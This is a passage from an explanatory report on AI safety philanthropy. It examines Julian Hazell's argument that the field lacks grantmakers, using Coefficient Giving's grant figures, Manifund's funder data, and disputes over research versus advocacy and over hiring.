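Readers worried more about where the trainees ended up. One argued that recruiting for Anthropic was harmful, so such programmes could do more harm than good. Another cited figures showing that 80% of alumni of MATS, a large AI safety training programme, worked on safety and 10% on making AI more capable. That reader thought the ratio still favoured the programme but was uneasy that 27% worked at AI companies. The job figures don't show whether safety researchers at AI companies make those companies safer or mainly help them compete,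 which determines whether their placements count as successes.

Hazell ended both the July list and the August essay by directing readers to the 2024 call for proposals. The team had hoped to accept applications indefinitely, but according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the call closed on 25 January 2026, after about 18 months. Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance funding to keep growing that year, but wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. In March, Hazell described the call as recently paused and gave much the same reason. As of July 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was likely to open more AI governance calls but had not decided when.

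### How likely he thought a catastrophe was

When he published the ten projects, Hazell wrote that there was "a real chance" that developers would, within the next decade, build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. In April 2024, he had written that without a serious effort to align and govern transformative AI, he expected progress over the next decade or two to bring unacceptable risk. He put that risk at "at least high single digits", presumably in per cent.

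The higher figures that sometimes appear next to his name are from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2 October 2025), she put existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She still thought that some generalists, people good at operations, writing and getting things done, should move from AI to biosecurity. Hazell quoted her at length later that autumn in *julianhazell's quick takes*. He added only that he hadn't thought about it much either, but was "quite confident" that such people should strongly consider biosecurity for their next job.

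On Cotra's figures, AI is about 7 to 30 times as great a risk as biology, so moving from AI to biosecurity makes sense only if a person can remove a share of the biological risk at least that many times larger than the share of AI risk they could have removed. Cotra thought this was plausible because biosecurity had fewer people and more straightforward work to do, such as detecting pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. She didn't estimate how much more a generalist could achieve there, and she relied partly on a colleague for the size of the risk. Replying to a reader, she guessed that the biological figure included people using AI to make weapons, but not a misaligned AI using such weapons to take over.

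The philosopher David Thorstad objected that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology. Cotra's colleague answered with the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. If Thorstad is right, the 1–3% is too high and the case for moving weakens. Hazell's advice still holds if the numbers are somewhat wrong, because he only asked people to consider moving.

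### Research, advocacy and who decides

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that AI safety funders wrongly favored research over advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that funders' own teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political one. He wrote that researchers had already produced many good proposals, but almost nobody was turning them into legislation and persuading politicians to pass it. He was criticizing five major funders, not Hazell personally, and he had a stake because his group needed such donors.

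Hazell's public lists partly fit the description. None of the ten projects was a lobbying group, and the 2024 call was mostly about developing and checking ideas. But his talent profiles had included a Washington professional, possibly from an advocacy group, who had worked across party lines. He saw a need for political skill, though he proposed few organisations that would use it directly.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Hazell's team, had explained the funder's approach in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risks from AI were, which ones mattered most, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. It therefore put most of its AI money into training people and basic research instead of campaigns for particular measures. It still funded groups that advocated policies, including some that contradicted one another and some that nearly all the leading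 AI companies opposed. Muehlhauser also warned against taking a rejection as a judgment of the work, since another funder might suit it better.

Green-Lowe's strongest reply is that waiting for more certainty is risky if AI is advancing quickly. Research can't change a law unless someone promotes it. But an advocate who gets the wrong law passed may do lasting damage, so who is right depends on whether the field already has proposals good enough to fight for.

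The same disagreement affects campaigns to pause AI development, which critics say large funders neglect. Muehlhauser later encouraged people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly, and called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also thought that public argument was only a small part of the work, and that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes on things like export controls and company safety policies.

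Donors' preferences also limit what the team can support. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for it, and that his team was short of promising groups, not money. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this understated the problem. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and said people would therefore hesitate to found groups that Good Ventures might not support. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong for AI governance, and Habryka conceded that he knew less about that area and that the share there could be much lower.

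Green-Lowe also objected to how funders choose grants. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored applications against written criteria. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to set similar goals and weights, but to be free to override the total score if they explained why.

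Hazell, by contrast, said when he introduced his ten projects that he had no spreadsheet that could turn a grant's details into an estimate of catastrophic risk reduced, and that he wouldn't have trusted the results if he had. Scores are easier to defend in housing, where a funder can count the apartments. Green-Lowe himself observed that AI governance offers little feedback on which grants worked, so the weights in any scoring system would start largely as guesses. Even so, written guesses would let outsiders see what a funder values and argue with it. The 2024 call gave applicants a list of criteria but no weights, and most people who sent an expression of interest received no feedback.

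## The argument that AI safety needs more grantmakers

Hazell published *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* on 30 March 2026, two months after Coefficient Giving's call for proposals closed. He argued that the whole field was passing up good grants because it had too few grantmakers (Hazell, 2026). He was writing for people who already know AI safety well. He thought most of them should continue in research, policy or advocacy, and that starting a very ambitious organisation might be an even more neglected path than grantmaking. But he believed they underrated grantmaking when comparing careers.

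### What the job involves

In passive grantmaking, someone sends in a proposal, and the grantmaker investigates it and recommends it to senior colleagues if it is good enough. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker works out what the field lacks and tries to bring it about, for example by pitching a project to possible founders or designing a new funding programme. Hazell thought even a week spent on a subject nobody had examined properly could turn up exciting opportunities. He spent about a third of his time at Coefficient Giving on other work, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring, and introducing people who might work together.

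Hazell complained that outsiders think passive grantmaking is just accepting or rejecting applications. Suppose two researchers ask for $400,000 for a year, half to check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies and half to run conferences. The grantmaker interviews them, then calls a former manager and an independent expert. She concludes that the checking is valuable but that another group already runs similar conferences. She asks for a new budget with $350,000 for checking, including a lawyer the applicants hadn't thought of hiring, and $50,000 for conferences. She also offers a second year at the same cost if they publish two good reports in the first ten months, so the request for $400,000 becomes a recommendation for up to $800,000. Finally, she has to explain the grant to a senior colleague who knows much less about the subject and may not find it as obvious as she does.

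That case is invented, but *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) describes a real one that went further. Jason Gross asked Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical AI safety team, for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to make more ambitious plans and ended up giving him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

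### The argument in numbers

Hazell's case has four steps:

1. The equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants.
2. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026.
3. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar rejected or delayed because staff had no time to evaluate them, while promising ideas for new projects went unexplored.
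4. Donors give more readily when skilled people can find and vet projects, so extra grantmakers would also increase the money available.

At $1 billion a year, 60 people would direct about $17 million each, and 30 people would direct about $33 million each. Hazell called his headcount a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has figures that help check this argument. Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals publicly, keeps a table of the main funders. In August 2026, the listed funders had 110 staff and had given about $550 million in 2025, or about $5 million per staff member. By November, the table included more funders, and the totals were about $566 million and 140 staff. These funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

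| Who counts as a grantmaker | People | Share of 2025 giving per person | Share of expected 2026 giving per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who investigate grants (Hazell) | 30–60 | $9–19 million | $31–62 million |
| Also leaders, advisers and similar roles (Hazell) | 70–90 | $6–8 million | $21–26 million |
| All AI safety staff, including support (Manifund) | 140 | $4 million | $13 million |

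The headcounts differ mainly because Manifund includes a share of the people who handle operations, communications and donor relations. It found 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams and raised that to 75 to allow for support staff. It counts 18 people at Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, but Longview's own *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives a figure of six AI grantmakers going into 2026. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund counts the ten people who run the organisation and leaves out the twelve part-time recommenders who assess the applications. Hazell's narrow count suits his argument better, because support staff don't assess proposals.

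Hazell's forecast for 2026 looks right about what funders plan to spend, but they may not spend it all on time. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the planned spending. As of Manifund's November update, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed $287 million in AI-related grants for the year, and three large grants missing from those lists bring the known total to about $527 million. Coefficient Giving publishes many grants late, which probably explains some of the gap. Any remaining gap would support Hazell's worry that funders were not on track to spend what they had.

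Dollars per person are a poor measure of impact, though. Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160 million in July 2026, about 17 times the combined value of the 1,276 small grants made by the training organisation BlueDot Impact by November. That doesn't mean whoever investigated the large grant did 17 times as much good. Active grantmaking also takes far more work per dollar at first, so a team that moves into it may deliberately direct less money per person.

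A different ratio makes the shortage look less severe. Marcus Abramovitch, who leads a fund on Manifund's platform, assumed 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, which is about three organisations of ten. He expected a grantmaker to handle more than that, especially as many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working in the field if funded. Abramovitch was not convinced, because that group could include almost anyone.

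Hazell suggested that readers estimate what they could achieve with $10 million to $30 million and a year to spend it. If a funded worker costs $200,000, then $20 million pays for 100 people. A grantmaker who could instead have done research as useful as one funded worker's has at least as much impact by making grants if one of those 100 people would have contributed nothing without the funding.

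The case for becoming a grantmaker is weaker than it first looks, because the money doesn't disappear if the grantmaker takes another job. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) estimates that a new recruit would move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the recruit the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The extra grantmaker therefore mostly gets money out sooner, which matters a great deal if transformative AI is a few years away but much less if it is decades away.

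### Evidence from past grants

The best evidence that staff numbers limit good grants comes from Mendel's team. He reported that the team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and that it thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the new staff had only been funding weaker proposals, the average impact per dollar should have fallen.

But the team was judging its own grants, and other things had changed besides its headcount. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, helped by a detailed call for proposals and a faster approval process. Staff still deserve some of the credit for the call, because they had to write it.

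Hazell gave a reason for his claim that grantmakers attract money, but no example. Berger reported that donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled their giving through Coefficient Giving in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes. Over roughly the same period, the team that works with donors grew from two people to ten, so fundraisers may deserve as much credit for the increase as grantmakers.

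Hazell quoted Berger on MATS, a training programme, as an example of what small early grants can achieve. Berger wrote that in 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to what would become MATS, then a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes several cohorts a year, each with about 100 fellows.

The grant records make this look less like an early bet on an AI safety programme. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes a $250,000 grant to Stanford in December 2019, almost certainly the one Berger meant. It was for educating students about global catastrophic risks, and the two academics in charge planned to spend it on things like student research and a speaker series. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records another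 $1.5 million in January 2021. Open Philanthropy did not recommend grants for MATS by name until later that year, when it recommended three totalling $195,000. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records about $1 million more for the second cohort.

These grants total nearly $3 million, though much of the money paid for other activities. The example is good evidence for backing capable people and funding what develops from their work, but weaker evidence that anyone could have spotted a future MATS in 2019.

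Hazell admitted that many of the most impressive successes he knew about were too sensitive to describe, so he was asking readers to "trust me bro". He advised anyone seriously considering the career to ask grantmakers privately for more evidence. That may help a job applicant, but other readers can give the undisclosed successes little weight.

The public examples are also a biased sample, since people talk about MATS because it succeeded. A fair test would count how many of the small, speculative grants made around the same time led nowhere. Some grants do go wrong. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published the guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* in 2026. It mentions grantmakers who regret funding advocacy that caused a political backlash or poor research that discredited a promising approach.

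The guide also describes how Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, start a fellowship teaching practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and a grant from Coefficient Giving persuaded it to go ahead. This supports his claim that grantmakers do more than choose between applications, although the institute might have started the fellowship later without him.

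Hazell had a personal stake in the conclusion. He was about to join Astralis, which he recommended to readers, and 80,000 Hours now lists him as its head of AI strategy. It is also flattering for anyone who has stayed in grantmaking to believe that grantmakers are scarce and valuable. His first-hand account of the queue at Coefficient Giving is still useful, but it would be stronger if it included a count of the proposals that staff shortages delayed or stopped.

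### Why not hire the people who apply?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked Hazell why funders didn't just hire some of the many bright young people who wanted grantmaking jobs.

Hazell replied that Coefficient Giving had little trouble attracting young applicants but much more trouble finding people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could manage others and set strategy. Funders were also cautious about giving a newcomer influence over large sums, since a busy manager can check a research draft more easily than a judgment about a grant. He said the organization had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

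Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers had to be senior. If so, he wrote in May, funders should say so in their advertisements instead of encouraging thousands of people to apply and then rejecting them. Muehlhauser answered that generalist roles often suited people just out of university, and gave Hazell and three colleagues as examples. Hazell agreed that seniority wasn't necessary, but said being bright wasn't enough. In his experience, many clever and committed applicants lacked other qualities the job needs, such as good judgment about people or the ability to spot gaps in the field. Another reader pointed out that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

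Muehlhauser had also said that Coefficient Giving extended its May deadline because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted an email in which the funder reported over 1,500 applications. Both statements make sense if very few of the 1,500 met the funder's standard, but then the shortage depends partly on where the funder sets that standard. Mendel said his team would lower its standard slightly, but he feared that lowering it a lot would do gradual, long-term harm. He acknowledged that this might be the wrong trade-off. When Muehlhauser cited managers' limited time, one reader told him to hire more managers. By mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles.

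Training could help, because grantmaking is hard to learn from the outside. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, a discussion among three writers, one participant said that policy research is public while grantmakers' reasoning "lives in Google Docs". MATS now offers a placement at Coefficient Giving, where fellows help lead grant investigations and plan new projects, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

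### Faster decisions or more founders

Another reader asked why funders should hire more grantmakers when they could investigate each grant less thoroughly. Hazell said in June that funders already seemed to be investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier, but admitted that he hadn't fully answered the question.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund moves a lot of money with a lighter process. In its main 2026 round, twelve part-time recommenders supported 115 grants worth $63 million, or about $5 million per recommender. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

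Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want a wider range of donors, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others are waiting because nobody has time to look at them again. Only this last group fits Hazell's account. Muehlhauser also suspected that recommenders with more time would have made some decisions differently. In 2026, the head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund said the process had caused confusion and delayed decisions.

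Hazell also answered the objection that someone else would fund the best projects anyway. He said good grants are less obvious than people think, and that grantmakers create projects as well as choose between them. The 80,000 Hours guide adds that a late grant can be useless. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving described two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. They probably would not have started their organisation if the funder had moved more slowly. But the guide warns of adverse selection. A proposal that other funders have passed over may be a missed opportunity, or they may have had good reasons to reject it.

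Aaron Scher argued in July that hiring more people to read proposals won't achieve much if funders have plenty of money but few strong applicants. In that case, the value of extra grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works, and Scher had not seen enough evidence that it does.

Coefficient Giving's staff have partly supported his description. Peter Favaloro, who was then setting up Open Philanthropy's technical safety team, said that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving, but that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent grants ready to make. In December 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributed the field's large gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications. Muehlhauser answers that grantmakers can use their time to find founders, and that his team has already had strong success doing so. In September 2026,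 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations, which should eventually provide better evidence.

*What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) proposed splitting up the work instead. Some people would identify what the field needs and write detailed project plans, and applicants would compete to carry them out. Grantmakers would only have to judge whether an applicant could do the job, which is easier than assessing an unfamiliar person and a new idea together. Hazell's list of ten projects was a small step in this direction.

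### The drawbacks

Mendel thought his team struggled to recruit mainly because it wanted people who could succeed in research, and most of them didn't want to leave research. Several of the drawbacks Hazell listed in an appendix would put these people off. Grantmakers cover too many subjects to study most of them in depth, and often have to rely on other people's judgment. Their work is also largely invisible, whereas a researcher can point to a paper with their name on it. Berger added that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies, which Coefficient Giving would not match.

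Active grantmaking can be frustrating as well, because nobody defines the task and it is easy to waste time. Grantmakers have to turn down people who care deeply about their ideas, sometimes only because staff are too busy. Applicants may try to mislead them, though Hazell found this less common than he had expected. Recipients can also take a grantmaker's carelessly worded email more seriously than the grantmaker intended.

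Hazell also mentioned the limits that funders' preferences place on grants. These hadn't been a major problem for him at Coefficient Giving, but he knew others who had struggled with them much more.
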